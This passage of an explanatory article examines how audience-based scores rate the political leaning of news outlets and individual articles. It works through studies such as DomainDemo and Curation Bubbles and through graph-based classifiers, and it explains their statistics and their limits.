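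The method worked well where the sides were clear. Stefanov and colleagues asked one person who knew American politics to label the 200 most retweeted accounts. Every account labeled left or right had an average score on the expected side, but this was an easy test, since nearly all of these accounts were strongly partisan. Of the 5,406 outlets in the data, 806 had a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. The outlets' scores were correlated with these ratings, though few outlets were rated far left.

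Another option is to start from politicians, whose parties are public, as *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* did. That study began with the 20 countries that had the most Twitter users with known locations, but dropped 12, including India and Brazil, because fewer than 40% of their politicians had an identifiable Twitter account.

### How well the scores agree with other ratings

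Yang and colleagues used rank correlations to compare DomainDemo's scores with six other ratings of the same sites. A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the sites, with 1 meaning an identical order and 0 meaning no relation.

| Compared with | What the rating is based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three other audience scores | Who the audience is | 0.940, 0.929 and 0.916 |
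| Media Bias/Fact Check | Reviewers' judgement of content | 0.765 |
| AllSides | Judgement of content by reviewers and the public | 0.736 |
| Crowd ratings | Crowd workers' judgement | 0.486 |

Audience scores agree with one another more than they agree with judgements of content. The audience scores in *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic*, which use tweets from 2020 and don't depend on voter records, also had their lowest correlation with crowd ratings, at 0.46. So the high correlations in the first row are good evidence that DomainDemo measures audiences correctly, but not that it measures what outlets publish.

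Part of the drop may be due to disagreement between raters, particularly among crowd workers, whose ratings agreed only weakly in the study mentioned earlier. The coarse rating categories explain little of it, because a score that sorted sites perfectly into five equally large categories would still have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ratings.

Audience scores also seem to match content more closely when the content is measured better. Braghieri and colleagues' text ratings, averaged by outlet, had a correlation of 0.87 with the Facebook audience scores. That figure covers different outlets from the correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that audiences follow content more closely than those correlations imply. The remaining difference may be real, since an outlet's reputation can attract or repel one side's users whatever its articles contain.

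These comparisons can only include sites that someone else has rated. DomainDemo has more than ten times as many sites as earlier datasets, so fewer than one in ten of its scores can be compared with any given earlier dataset. The unrated sites are probably obscure, with few sharers and noisy scores.

Researchers who are unsure which rating to trust can repeat their analysis with several. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) scored search results with five scales, including the audience scores of Bakshy and Robertson, a crowd rating, and a scale based on how news articles depict the two parties. A finding that holds on all five doesn't depend on whether "leaning" refers to the audience or the content.

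### Why zero does not mean neutral

A rank correlation can't show whether a scale has its zero in the right place. If Yang and colleagues had used raw counts, every site with sharers on both sides would have moved in the same direction, but the order of the sites would not have changed, so all the correlations in the table would have been the same.

In DomainDemo, cnn.com has a score of −0.132, which means that Democrats in the panel were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to have shared it. The score doesn't mean that CNN's coverage is nearly balanced or slightly left of neutral. Media Bias/Fact Check rated CNN "Left" when Stefanov and colleagues made their comparison. The score also depends on the baseline. In a panel with two Democrats for every Republican, raw counts from the same tweets would put CNN at about −0.45.

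A site can score close to zero because it is even-handed or because it publishes partisan articles from both sides. Links to Apple News, which carries articles from many publishers, fell in the middle band on four of Stefanov and colleagues' eight topics. A site can also score close to zero if one side shares it in agreement and the other in anger. DomainDemo counts both kinds of share because it includes quote tweets, which Eady and colleagues left out.

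Outlets that raters place in the centre don't necessarily score zero either. Stefanov and colleagues' labeller put only two of the 200 accounts in the centre, Reuters and C-SPAN (a channel that broadcasts government proceedings). Reuters scored 0.55 and C-SPAN 0.28, and positive scores in that study are on the left.

The 2018 Twitter scores show the same tendency for mainstream newspapers, with the Washington Post at −0.234 and the New York Times at −0.260. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, warn that scores slightly left of zero do not imply a left-leaning bias. Sorting sites into "left" and "right" at zero would put both newspapers in the same class as the socialist magazine Jacobin, at −0.803.

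It is safer to compare sites or groups with each other, because this doesn't require deciding which outlet is neutral. Robertson and colleagues did this in a study of the news that Americans saw in Google's results and the news they visited. In 2020, the average scores for strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by 0.037 in the search results, which the researchers liken to the gap between the Washington Post and the New York Times. For all the news sites that people visited, the difference was 0.134, the same as between Fox News (0.608) and Breitbart (0.742).

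## Does the score hold for a single article?

An outlet's audience score averages everything people shared from the site, so it can be accurate for the outlet but wrong for many of its articles. Most research still applies it to single articles. A Wall Street Journal editorial and a Wall Street Journal report on a hacking inquiry then get the same score, regardless of who shared each one.

A few researchers have scored articles directly. Bakshy and colleagues scored articles shared on Facebook, then averaged the scores by site. Potash and colleagues (2017) classified articles about the crisis in Ukraine by which side was likely to share them. *Scalable News Slant Measurement Using Twitter* (2017) describes a method that needs no voter records because it estimates an article's slant from the tweets about it and a set of "landmark" Democratic and Republican accounts. The estimates matched those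 of crowd workers, but this is limited evidence because crowd workers agreed only weakly with each other in earlier research.

The fullest test is *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025), which compared article scores with outlet scores on Twitter and Facebook.

### How a moderate average can hide one-sided articles

Suppose the Ledger publishes ten articles and each gets 100 shares. If half of each article's shares come from the left and half from the right, every article scores 0 and so does the Ledger. But the Ledger also scores 0 if only the left shares five of the articles and only the right shares the other five, and then the outlet's score is wrong for all ten.

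An outlet at −1 can't have articles with different scores, because every share of every article must come from the left. If an outlet's articles get equal numbers of shares and their scores average m, the standard deviation of those scores can't exceed √(1 − m²), because every score lies between −1 and +1. The limit is 1 for an outlet at 0, about 0.81 at −0.59 and about 0.44 at −0.9.

Moderate outlets therefore have more room for one-sided articles, but they may not use it. Green and colleagues expected that they would, because people on Twitter or Facebook share single stories that suit them, whereas a newspaper used to reach its readers as a package. Republicans, for example, may share a New York Times story that helps their party. Such a story can even be more convincing when it comes from a source that people consider neutral or hostile. The researchers call the result a "curation bubble",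 a set of users who share and see stories with the same partisan appeal from many outlets.

### Scoring articles on two platforms

Green and colleagues used Twitter data from about 1.6 million accounts that they had matched to TargetSmart's voter file, as in DomainDemo. They collected the links these users posted or retweeted in 2017 and 2018, leaving out quote tweets as Eady and colleagues did. They kept articles with at least ten shares, used software to pick out the political ones, and dropped outlets with fewer than 1,000 shares in total. That left 369,675 articles from 718 sites.

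The voter file gives each user a likelihood, from 0 to 100, of identifying as a Democrat. Each share counts as

(50 − likelihood) / 50

and the article's score is the average over its shares. If three users with likelihoods of 90, 80 and 40 share an article, their values are −0.8, −0.6 and +0.2, and the article scores −0.4. A user at 95 moves the score further than a user at 75, although a simple count would treat both as Democrats.

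Unlike DomainDemo's formula, this one doesn't correct for how many users each side has. The average over all shares on Twitter was −0.39, so an article with a typical audience scores −0.39, and one that scores 0 has an audience well to the right of the panel's average. The formula also counts shares instead of people.

The Facebook data cover January 2017 to February 2021. Facebook sorted users into five groups, from very liberal (−2) to very conservative (+2), based on the political pages they liked. Green and colleagues averaged these values over an article's shares and rescaled the result to run from −1 to +1. Only about a quarter of users like a political page and so belong to a group, but Braghieri and colleagues found that these users made 87% of the shares in their sample of news articles.

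Facebook adds random noise to every count it releases. This technique, a form of differential privacy, limits how much the counts can reveal about any one person. The noise is large enough that some very partisan articles appear to have a negative number of shares from the other side. Popular and obscure articles get the same amount of noise, so it matters least for popular ones. Green and colleagues therefore kept only articles with at least 1,000 shares, 10,000 views, 5,000 clicks and 5,000 reactions. After they removed non-political articles and sites with fewer than ten articles, 214,995 articles from 780 sites remained.

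### Two New York Times editorials

An article's score will differ a little from its outlet's score by chance alone, so the researchers needed to know how large a difference chance could produce. On Twitter, the New York Times had a score of −0.59, and the values of its individual shares had a standard deviation of 0.59. If every article's sharers were a random draw from the paper's usual sharers, 99% of articles with n shares would score within

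−0.59 ± 2.57 × 0.59/√n

One editorial criticising a court decision on voter registration had 75 shares and scored −0.72. That score falls within the formula's range of −0.76 to −0.41, so the editorial may have had the paper's usual audience.

Another editorial denounced the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman. It had 175 shares, for which the range is −0.70 to −0.47, but it scored +0.25, about 19 standard errors from the paper's average. The outlet's score would have put this editorial's audience firmly on the left, when it was on the right.

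The same formula shows how many shares an article needs before its own score means much:

| Shares | 99% margin | Range for an article with the paper's usual audience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.48 | −1.00 to −0.11 |
| 23 | ±0.32 | −0.91 to −0.27 |
| 100 | ±0.15 | −0.74 to −0.44 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | −0.64 to −0.54 |

With only ten shares, a typical New York Times article can score anywhere from the far left to nearly 0. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 takes about 230 shares, and halving any margin takes four times as many.

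These margins are too narrow if shares aren't independent, and often they aren't. When a conservative commentator posts an article and 24 followers retweet it, the 25 shares may hold little more information than one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 175 shares of the Scalise editorial came from seven such clusters, each with a single political leaning. The margin would then be 0.57, the same as for seven shares, and the range would extend up to about −0.02. The editorial, at +0.25, would still be outside the range. An article with 175 shares and a score of −0.30 would be inside it, although it counts as unusual under the original formula. A large difference is therefore convincing evidence of an unusual audience, but a small one is doubtful when the shares may have come through a few accounts.

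### Which outlets vary most

With enough shares, even a trivial difference from the outlet's score becomes statistically significant. Green and colleagues therefore widened each range by 0.1 at both ends, which is about the difference between the scores of Breitbart and National Review, and counted the articles that still fell outside. They report results for six outlets, including Reason, a libertarian magazine; RT, a Russian state broadcaster; and Mediaite, which mostly posts clips of pundits and politicians from both sides.

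| Outlet | Articles with an unusual audience, Twitter | Articles with an unusual audience, Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 3% | 15% |
| New York Times | 5% | 21% |
| Reason | 13% | 57% |
| RT | 14% | 77% |
| Wall Street Journal | 21% | 91% |
| Mediaite | 39% | 95% |

Much of the gap between the platforms comes from the number of shares. Every Facebook article in the data had at least 1,000, so the test could detect differences not much larger than 0.1. On Twitter, an article with ten shares could count as unusual for the New York Times only if it scored above −0.01. Even with 23 shares, it could never count as unusually left-wing, because the widened range runs past −1. The Twitter figures are therefore too low. On Facebook, 91% of the Wall Street Journal's articles had audiences measurably different from the paper's average, but those audiences weren't necessarily one-sided.

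The order of the outlets is nearly the same on both platforms and supports the argument about moderate averages. Among Twitter outlets with similar numbers of articles and shares, Green and colleagues found that the proportion of unusual articles fell by about 4 percentage points for every 0.1 that an outlet's score moved away from zero. On Facebook it fell by nearly 10 points. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since outlets near the ends of the scale have less room to vary. A moderate outlet's articles could still all have had similar scores, but in these data they vary.

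The researchers also repeated the Twitter test without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For each article, they drew 1,000 random samples of the outlet's sharers and checked whether the article's real score fell outside the results. The share of articles whose score did so stayed at 5% for the New York Times but rose to 24% for the Wall Street Journal and 49% for Mediaite.

The Wall Street Journal illustrates how much the audiences for one outlet's articles can differ. Its Twitter score was −0.34, close to the average for all shares in the data. Among its articles with at least 250 shares, the ten with the most left-leaning audiences scored between −0.71 and −0.68. All ten were news reports, and most were awkward for Republicans, such as "Trump Organization Tied to Deal to Keep Stormy Daniels Quiet". The ten with the most right-leaning audiences scored between +0.46 and +0.54, and most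 were opinion pieces attacking the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. But two of those ten have headlines that read like ordinary economic news, including "U.S. Consumer Confidence Hits 14-Year High". Good economic news helped Republicans because a Republican was president. Separating opinion from news would therefore account for much, but not all, of the split.

These twenty articles are the extremes. On Twitter, about four in five Wall Street Journal articles had audiences that the test couldn't distinguish from the paper's average.

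Scoring articles instead of outlets also changes the estimated leaning of the people who share them. Green and colleagues scored Twitter users by averaging the scores of what they shared. Among users who were unlikely to be Democrats, 28% fell to the right of zero with outlet scores and 39% with article scores. Some of this increase comes from the method itself, because a user's own share counts toward the article's score. If nine people whose values average −0.4 share an article and a tenth person with a value of +0.8 also shares it, the tenth share moves the article's score from −0.4 to −0.28. The effect disappears for articles with thousands of shares, but many articles on Twitter had a few dozen at most.

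### Do article scores reflect what the articles are about?

To test whether an article's unusual audience reflects its content, Green and colleagues asked nine graduate students and postdocs to judge 1,000 of the Twitter stories. The coders saw each story's headline and, where available, the short text that appears with a link on social media, and could open the article if they needed more. Each coder judged whether 500 stories would appeal more to Democrats (−1), to Republicans (+1) or to both equally (0). Their agreement was fairly low, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.67 after the researchers dropped one coder who often disagreed with the rest.

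The averaged judgements correlated at 0.75 with the articles' own scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. Article scores alone explained 55% of the variation in the judgements, and adding outlet scores raised this only to 57%.

But in choosing the 1,000 stories, the researchers favoured those with a larger gap between their own score and their outlet's score, so that coders couldn't do well just by recognising the outlet. As a result, the outlet's score describes the audience poorly for many stories in the sample. In a random sample, the two scores would be close together for most stories, and the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 would probably shrink. The selection may also have made the article scores in the sample somewhat less accurate, since a story with only ten or fifteen shares can have a large gap by chance.

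The test is therefore good evidence that when the two scores disagree, the article's own score usually better indicates who the story appeals to. It doesn't show how much accuracy a researcher would gain by switching to article scores for all news.

### When a neutral article inherits its outlet's audience

Judging which party a story will appeal to is close to predicting its audience. Braghieri and colleagues made a harder comparison, between an article's audience and the slant of its text, which they rated with a language model trained on expert judgements. About 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them. On the scale from −2.5 to +2.5, the New York Times and Fox News differed by 0.88 on average, yet at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way.

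Random measurement errors make articles from the same outlet look more different than they are, which could have inflated the 70%. The researchers therefore calculated this figure from the experts' ratings instead of the model's predictions. They also estimated the error from the disagreements between the two experts and subtracted it.

To measure the leaning of each article's audience, they counted liberal (L) and conservative (C) clicks on Facebook and scored the article as (C − L)/(C + L). They used only the 38,064 articles with more than 8,962 clicks, to limit the effect of the noise Facebook adds to protect privacy. The audience scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the slant of the text.

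Most of the text ratings clustered around the middle, while the audience scores clustered towards the two ends, even for articles whose text the model rated exactly neutral. Among those neutral articles, the audience score correlated at 0.85 with the score that Bakshy and colleagues had given the outlet. The Associated Press story about child brides, which had four different audiences for the same text, was an extreme case of a common pattern.

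It is safer to infer that an article with a mixed audience has a moderate text. Most articles with audience scores between −0.5 and +0.5 did, and the model rated the texts of only 37 as extreme. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the task reread those 37 and agreed with the model in 70% of cases that the text was extreme and about which way it leaned. One of the 37 was a column about socialism in Venezuela by Bret Stephens, a conservative who writes for the New York Times. Its audience was probably mixed because it appeared in that newspaper.

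These results seem to conflict with Green and colleagues' conclusion that article scores reflect the story and not its source. But Green's team deliberately chose stories whose audiences differed from the outlet's usual one, and something about the story probably caused the difference. When an article has the same audience as everything else on the site, its score doesn't show whether the story or the outlet attracted that audience. A neutral report and a left-wing column in the same left-leaning paper can both score −0.6.

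### Whether the two sides read different articles

Article scores also matter to the debate over how much the left and right differ in the news they read. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) studied nearly all American Facebook users and about 640,000 web addresses. According to Braghieri and colleagues, the study showed that Democrats and Republicans tend to read different outlets and, even more so, different articles. It also included Facebook's pages and groups, which may explain why it found more separation than earlier research on friends had. Green and colleagues point out that people follow a political page for its politics, whereas they may stay friends with a relative whose politics they disagree with.

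The segregation index used in this debate is the average conservative share of an article's audience across all clicks by conservatives, minus the same average across all clicks by liberals. If conservatives click on articles whose audiences are 75% conservative on average, and liberals on articles whose audiences are 25% conservative, the index is 0.5. It would be 0 if both sides clicked on the same articles in the same proportions, and 1 if they had no articles in common.

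The index can be high even when the two sides read articles with the same slant. Braghieri and colleagues calculated an index of 0.63 for the popular articles in their data, and 0.51 when they kept only those with a neutral text. Most of the separation would therefore remain if everyone read only neutral articles, because liberals would read them on one set of sites and conservatives on another.

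The index also tends to rise with finer categories when data are sparse. If only two people click on an article and both happen to be conservative, its audience looks entirely conservative, even if the outlet has thousands of readers from both sides. This should matter little for a study of nearly all American Facebook users, but it could mislead anyone who calculates the index from a small panel.

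Braghieri and colleagues avoided both problems by using the gap in text slant between the articles the two parties clicked, which was 0.78. Dividing it by 5, the length of their scale, gives an index of 0.16. When they gave every article its outlet's average slant instead, the index fell to 0.10. Before rounding, the article-level index is 53% higher. Partisans therefore choose different articles within the same outlet, which outlet scores don't capture. At the New York Times, the average article that conservatives clicked was 0.22 points to the right of the average article that liberals clicked. At the New York Post, the difference was 0.69.

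Some of this may be specific to social media. The same researchers used late-2019 browsing histories from 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans to compare visits that began on social media with visits that began on an outlet's homepage. The overall gap in slant between the parties was about the same, at 0.52 and 0.50 points respectively. The gap within outlets, however, was 0.12 for visits from social media and 0.01 for visits from homepages. This weakly supports the idea that sharing separates individual stories from the rest of an outlet's coverage, since the 0.12 was statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the pattern is real, an outlet score may be good enough for studying people who go straight to a news site, but less so for people who find news through what others share.

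### Most articles have too few shares

An article can be scored only if people share it, and most articles get few shares. Braghieri and colleagues collected about a million articles from about 100 leading outlets. Only 22% of them had at least 100 public shares on Facebook, the minimum for Facebook to include them in its data, and less than 4% (38,064) had enough clicks for a reliable audience score. Facebook has the exact counts, so it could score far more articles than outside researchers can.

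Widely shared articles aren't a random selection either. About 11% of articles with centrist text reached 100 public shares, compared with more than 40% of those with strongly slanted text. Opinion pieces were also more common among widely shared articles than among everything the outlets published. A dataset of article scores therefore underrepresents moderate articles and would give a misleading picture of what news outlets produce.

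For an article with few shares, a researcher can combine the two scores. A standard statistical approach gives the article's own score a weight of

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the outlet's score the remaining weight, 1 − w. Here n is the number of shares, σ is how much individual shares vary (0.59 for the New York Times) and τ is how much the outlet's articles truly differ from one another. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a New York Times article scores 0. If it has ten shares, w is about 0.53 and the combined estimate is −0.27. If it has 100 shares, w is about 0.92 and the estimate is −0.05. An outlet whose articles vary more, such as Mediaite, would have a larger τ, so its articles' own scores would count for more even with few shares.

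This estimate uses only the number of sharers and their average leaning. Two articles from the same paper, each with ten shares and a score of 0, get the same estimate even if one was shared by people who usually post campaign news and the other by people who usually post about local schools. Algorithms that work on the whole network of users and articles can use such differences to make up for missing shares.

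## How does an algorithm classify an article from the sharing graph?

An audience score uses only the people who shared an article, but a sharing graph links each user to every article the user has shared. If nobody knows the politics of an article's sharers, an algorithm can use the graph to look at what else they shared, who else shared those articles, and so on until it reaches a user or an article with a known leaning. It can therefore classify thousands of articles and users at once from a few whose leaning is already known.

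Reported accuracies for such algorithms have exceeded 90%, but the algorithms may only be recognising the outlet that published an article rather than detecting the article's own leaning.

### Labels that travel along votes

In *Classifying the Political Leaning of News Articles and Users from User Votes*, Zhou, Resnick and Mei (2011) collected votes from Digg, a website where users voted for stories they liked. The data covered 5.2 million votes by 74,844 users on 84,433 political stories, most of them from 2009 and 2010. A vote is a clearer sign of approval than a link in a post, because it is hard to mock a story by voting for it.

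Their method is called label propagation. Every user and every story gets a score F between 0 (liberal) and 1 (conservative), and the algorithm repeatedly replaces each score with the average of the scores it is linked to. In the most accurate of the three versions they tried, the rule amounts to

F_i ← (k_i y_i + Σ_j w_ij F_j) / (k_i + Σ_j w_ij)

- The sums run over every node j linked to node i. For a story, these are the users who voted for it.
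- w_ij is the weight of the link, which is 1 for a vote.
- y_i is the node's label, 0 or 1, if it has one.
- k_i is how much the label counts. It is 0 for nodes without a label.

Suppose Ana and Ben voted for a Ledger article labelled liberal, Cal voted for a Courier article labelled conservative, and all three voted for a third article that has no label. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix the liberal article's score at 0 and the conservative article's at 1, and start the three users and the unlabelled article at 0.5. Each round updates the users' scores first, then the unlabelled article's.

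| Round | Ana | Ben | Cal | Unlabelled article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Final | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In round 1, Ana's score is the average of the Ledger article (0) and the unlabelled one (0.5). The unlabelled article's score then becomes the average of the three users' scores. It ends up at 0.33, on the liberal side, although nobody had labelled any of its voters. If Ana also voted for a fourth article that nobody else voted for, that article would end up at 0.17, the same as Ana, and no other score would change.

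The real algorithm lets the scores of labelled nodes change, because some labels are wrong. The best value of k for labelled nodes was 9, so a labelled story with 22 votes (the median) gets 9/31 of its score from its label and the rest from its voters, who can outweigh the label.

Zhou and colleagues also corrected for one side being more common than the other, as DomainDemo does by comparing rates. They divided each node's conservative score by the conservative share of the whole graph and its liberal score by the liberal share, then assigned the node to the side with the larger result. If the conservative share were 0.25, the article with a conservative score of 0.33 would count as conservative, because 0.33/0.25 is larger than 0.67/0.75.

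The labels came from four sources. A news report provided labels for 104 users by naming members of a conservative group that organised to vote down liberal stories, along with the liberal users they targeted. Two students classified another 131 users from their comments. Directories supplied labels for 240 political blogs, and six crowd workers agreed unanimously on labels for 307 stories. Zhou and colleagues hid a tenth of the labels at a time and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. It was right for 96.3% of articles and 99.6% of users. A text classifier that used headlines and short excerpts could not classify about one in ten articles and was right for 92.0% of the rest.

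These figures cover only clear cases. The crowd workers had rated 960 stories, so they disagreed on two thirds of them. When Zhou and colleagues counted those stories as neither liberal nor conservative, the accuracy of one version of the algorithm fell to 72.4%, while a text classifier reached 85.7%. Under a looser rule, which assigned a story to a side if more than two thirds of its ratings agreed, the algorithm reached 74.8% and the text classifier 73.9%. Votes were good at separating clearly liberal stories from clearly conservative ones, but much worse at identifying stories that were neither.

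Zhou and colleagues also tested which links to include. Links between friends on Digg made the results worse, as did links between stories with similar wording, since "thumbs up to healthcare reform" and "thumbs down to healthcare reform" use nearly the same words. Adding a node for each website and linking it to all the website's stories improved the results, most of all when each such link counted as much as fifty votes. An unlabelled story with 22 votes then takes 50/72 of its score, or about 69%, from its website, so for a typical story the website had more influence than all the voters combined.

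### Adding whom the sharers follow

Li and Goldwasser (2019), in *Encoding Social Information with Graph Convolutional Networks for Political Perspective Detection*, used Twitter instead of Digg and a neural network instead of a simple average. They gathered 10,385 articles on 2,020 news events from two aggregators, AllSides and Memeorandum, and found 1,604 Twitter users who often shared them. They also chose 135 political accounts, mostly politicians, political journalists and organisations. Their graph has two kinds of links:

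- A user is linked to every article he or she shared. The average article had 23 sharers, so the average user shared about 150 of the articles.
- A user is linked to every political account he or she follows, which was 20 on average.

A graph convolutional network is a neural network that describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Li and Goldwasser's version does this twice:

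V = softmax(Â tanh(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾)

1. X identifies each node and contains nothing else about it. Multiplying X by W⁽⁰⁾ gives each node its own list of 16 numbers, which training adjusts.
2. Â records which nodes are linked. Multiplying by it replaces each node's list with a weighted average of its own list and its neighbours' lists. The function tanh then squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.
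3. W⁽¹⁾ mixes the numbers in each list, again in a way that training adjusts. The second multiplication by Â averages over neighbours once more.
4. The softmax function turns each list into positive numbers that add up to 1. A small classifier uses the resulting description of an article, a row of V, to choose left, centre or right.

This simplified example of how the information moves uses one number per node instead of 16 and plain averages, without tanh, softmax or the adjustable weights. Ana and Ben follow a Democratic senator, who starts at −1. Cal follows a Republican senator, who starts at +1. Ana, Ben and Cal all share the same article, and the three users and the article start at 0.

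| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first averaging | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 |
| After the second averaging | | | | −0.08 |

Ana's −0.33 is the average of Ana's own 0, the senator's −1 and the article's 0. The article stays at 0 after the first round because all its neighbours started at 0. In the second round, it averages its own 0 with its neighbours' new scores of −0.33, −0.33 and +0.33, and moves slightly to the left. In two rounds, an article can receive information only from its sharers, the political accounts they follow and the other articles they shared.

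Unlike label propagation, which treats every share alike, this network can learn that shares from different people mean different things. It has 16 adjustable numbers for each user, so it can distinguish two groups of sharers even if they have the same average leaning.

Looking beyond direct links appears to improve accuracy. Li and Goldwasser also tried a simpler method that gives directly linked nodes similar descriptions. It classified 74.7% of articles correctly, compared with 88.7% for the graph convolutional network.

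### Combining the graph with the text

Li and Goldwasser removed outlets' names from the articles and trained a second network on the text. It was a hierarchical LSTM, an older type of language model that reads the words of each sentence in order and then the sentences of the article in order. Each article then had two descriptions, one from the text (a_t) and one from the graph (a_g). They trained the two networks together and added a penalty when an article's descriptions didn't match:

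L_align = −Σ_a log P(a_g | a_t), where P(a_g | a_t) = exp(a_t · a_g) / Σ_b exp(a_t · b_g)

The sum in the denominator runs over all articles b, so P is high only if an article's text description is closer to its own graph description than to those of other articles. Suppose two articles have the graph descriptions (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the first article's text description is (1, 0), P is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the penalty is 0.13. If the text description is (0, 1), P is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary classification errors of the two networks, with equal weight for all three.

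The researchers divided the articles into training and test sets in three ways. One division was random, and another kept all articles about the same event in the same set. For the third, they sorted the articles by date into three equal parts, trained on one part and tested on the other two.

| Accuracy | Random split | Split by event | Split by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.5% |
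| Text alone | 74.6% | 73.6% | 67.0% |
| Graph alone | 88.7% | 88.8% | 81.1% |
| Text and graph combined | 91.7% | 91.7% | 86.2% |
| Combined, with a tenth of the test articles' links | 81.5% | 80.9% | 76.8% |

Li and Goldwasser attribute the lower figures for the time split to the changing vocabulary of the news. This can't be the whole explanation, because classification from the graph, which contains no words, also lost more than seven points of accuracy. The articles span eight years, and many users were probably active for only part of that time. The time split also only partly tests prediction, since in one of its three rounds the networks trained on the newest articles and classified older ones.

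Training with the graph also seemed to improve the text network. When it predicted from text alone, its accuracy on the random split rose from 74.6% to 86.8%. But the penalty as written covers every article in the graph, including the test articles. If it was applied that way, the text network had already adjusted to information about who shared the test articles, and it would be less accurate on an article that nobody has shared yet.

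The most surprising result is in the row with a tenth of the links. Each test article there has about two sharers, too few for a useful audience score, yet the algorithm still classified 76.1% of articles correctly on the random split using the graph alone.

### Learning from political accounts alone

The results so far depend on thousands of labelled articles. Li and Goldwasser also tried distant supervision, training a classifier on indirect labels, in this case the known politics of the 135 political accounts. The graph network learns to classify those accounts and then applies what it has learned to the articles, much as in the example with the two senators. The text network has no true labels, so it trains on the graph network's predictions as if they were correct.

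The graph network alone reached 63.7% this way. Training the two networks together raised the best combined result to 72.2%, close to the 74.6% that the text network had reached with labelled articles. This method is useful where nobody has rated any articles but the politicians' parties are known. It is also a somewhat fairer test of whether sharing reveals politics, because the network isn't trained on which outlet's articles have which label, though the results are still checked against the same labels as before.

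### Whose leaning do the labels describe?

Li and Goldwasser write that the aggregators indicate the bias of each article, but the source they cite for this is a page on how AllSides rates media outlets. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) state in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* that each article in this dataset has the label of the outlet that published it.

Some examples that Li and Goldwasser print support this. Two articles labelled "right" have the headlines "Donald Trump will let James Comey testify" and "Boston Marathon bombs: how investigators use technology to identify suspects". The second doesn't seem right-wing.

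In two other collections from AllSides, all or nearly all articles have the same label as their outlet. *HearHere* (2024), which describes a system for showing people more varied news, gives each of its 719,256 articles the rating of its outlet. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, describe their 34,737 articles as individually rated, but only 1,080 of them, or 3.1%, have a different label from their outlet. An algorithm that labelled every article by its outlet alone would therefore be right for 96.9% of that collection. If Li and Goldwasser's labels follow the outlets at least as closely, recognising outlets could account for all of their 91.7%.

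The graph could reveal an article's outlet even though it has no nodes for outlets and the researchers removed outlet names from the text. Suppose Dee shares 150 articles, of which 120 come from the Courier. The Courier's articles in the training set are all labelled "right", so training adjusts Dee's 16 numbers until the network tends to classify articles Dee shares as "right". When Dee shares a new Courier article, the network classifies it as "right" regardless of its content. A few regular sharers can identify an outlet in this way, which may be why two sharers per article were enough for 76%.

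None of the three splits prevents this, because each can put articles from the same outlet in both the training and test sets. The articles come from only 86 outlets, an average of about 120 per outlet.

Outlet labels may also understate how accurately the graph classifies articles. Green and colleagues found that about one in five Wall Street Journal articles had an unusual audience on Twitter. If an algorithm correctly detected from the graph that conservatives had shared an article from a centrist outlet, a test using outlet labels would count this as an error.

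### What experiment would settle it

One test is to train the algorithm on articles from some outlets and test it on articles from others. When Baly and colleagues did this with a language model that classified articles by their text, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 36.8%, which is worse than always choosing the most common label. Researchers could test Li and Goldwasser's network the same way by withholding the labels of every article from a dozen of the 86 outlets. Its accuracy would hold up only if it had learned something about the users' politics that also applies to outlets it had not seen, rather than mostly memorising which users go with which outlets.

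Even with a good result, the network might only be placing each new outlet correctly on the left or right and then giving the same label to everything the outlet publishes. That would be useful for rating unfamiliar websites, but the network would not be classifying individual articles.

Baly and colleagues collected the Twitter biographies of up to 1,000 followers of each outlet and averaged them into a single description. Their classifier used only this description, so it had to give all of an outlet's articles the same label. It labelled 62.7% of articles from outlets not used in training correctly. The test had 12 outlets with 100 articles each, so this is roughly equivalent to getting seven or eight outlets right. Audience information seems to help classify articles from new outlets, but 12 outlets are too few to say how much.

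To test whether the graph can classify individual articles, researchers need articles that people have rated individually and whose leaning differs from that of their outlet. They could start with Baly and colleagues' 1,080 exceptions. An algorithm that only recognises outlets would misclassify nearly all of them. Researchers could also replace each article's sharers with those of a randomly chosen article from the same outlet. If the accuracy stayed the same, the article's own sharers had contributed nothing to it.

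Zhou and colleagues came closest to this, because their crowd workers rated individual stories. But their accuracy figures count only stories on which all six workers agreed, and they did not report how well the website alone would have predicted those ratings.

Researchers could also test how much information about the outlet the graph network's descriptions of articles contain. Chun and colleagues ran this test on six text models trained only to predict political leaning. They froze each model, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict the outlet. The models identified the right outlet for 54% to 78% of articles, so their descriptions contained a good deal of information about the source.

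A graph could plausibly pass these tests. In Green and colleagues' sample of stories with unusual audiences, article scores matched human judgements better than outlet scores did. The sharing data therefore contain information about individual articles, but Li and Goldwasser's results don't show whether their network uses it.

### From sharing graphs to other graphs

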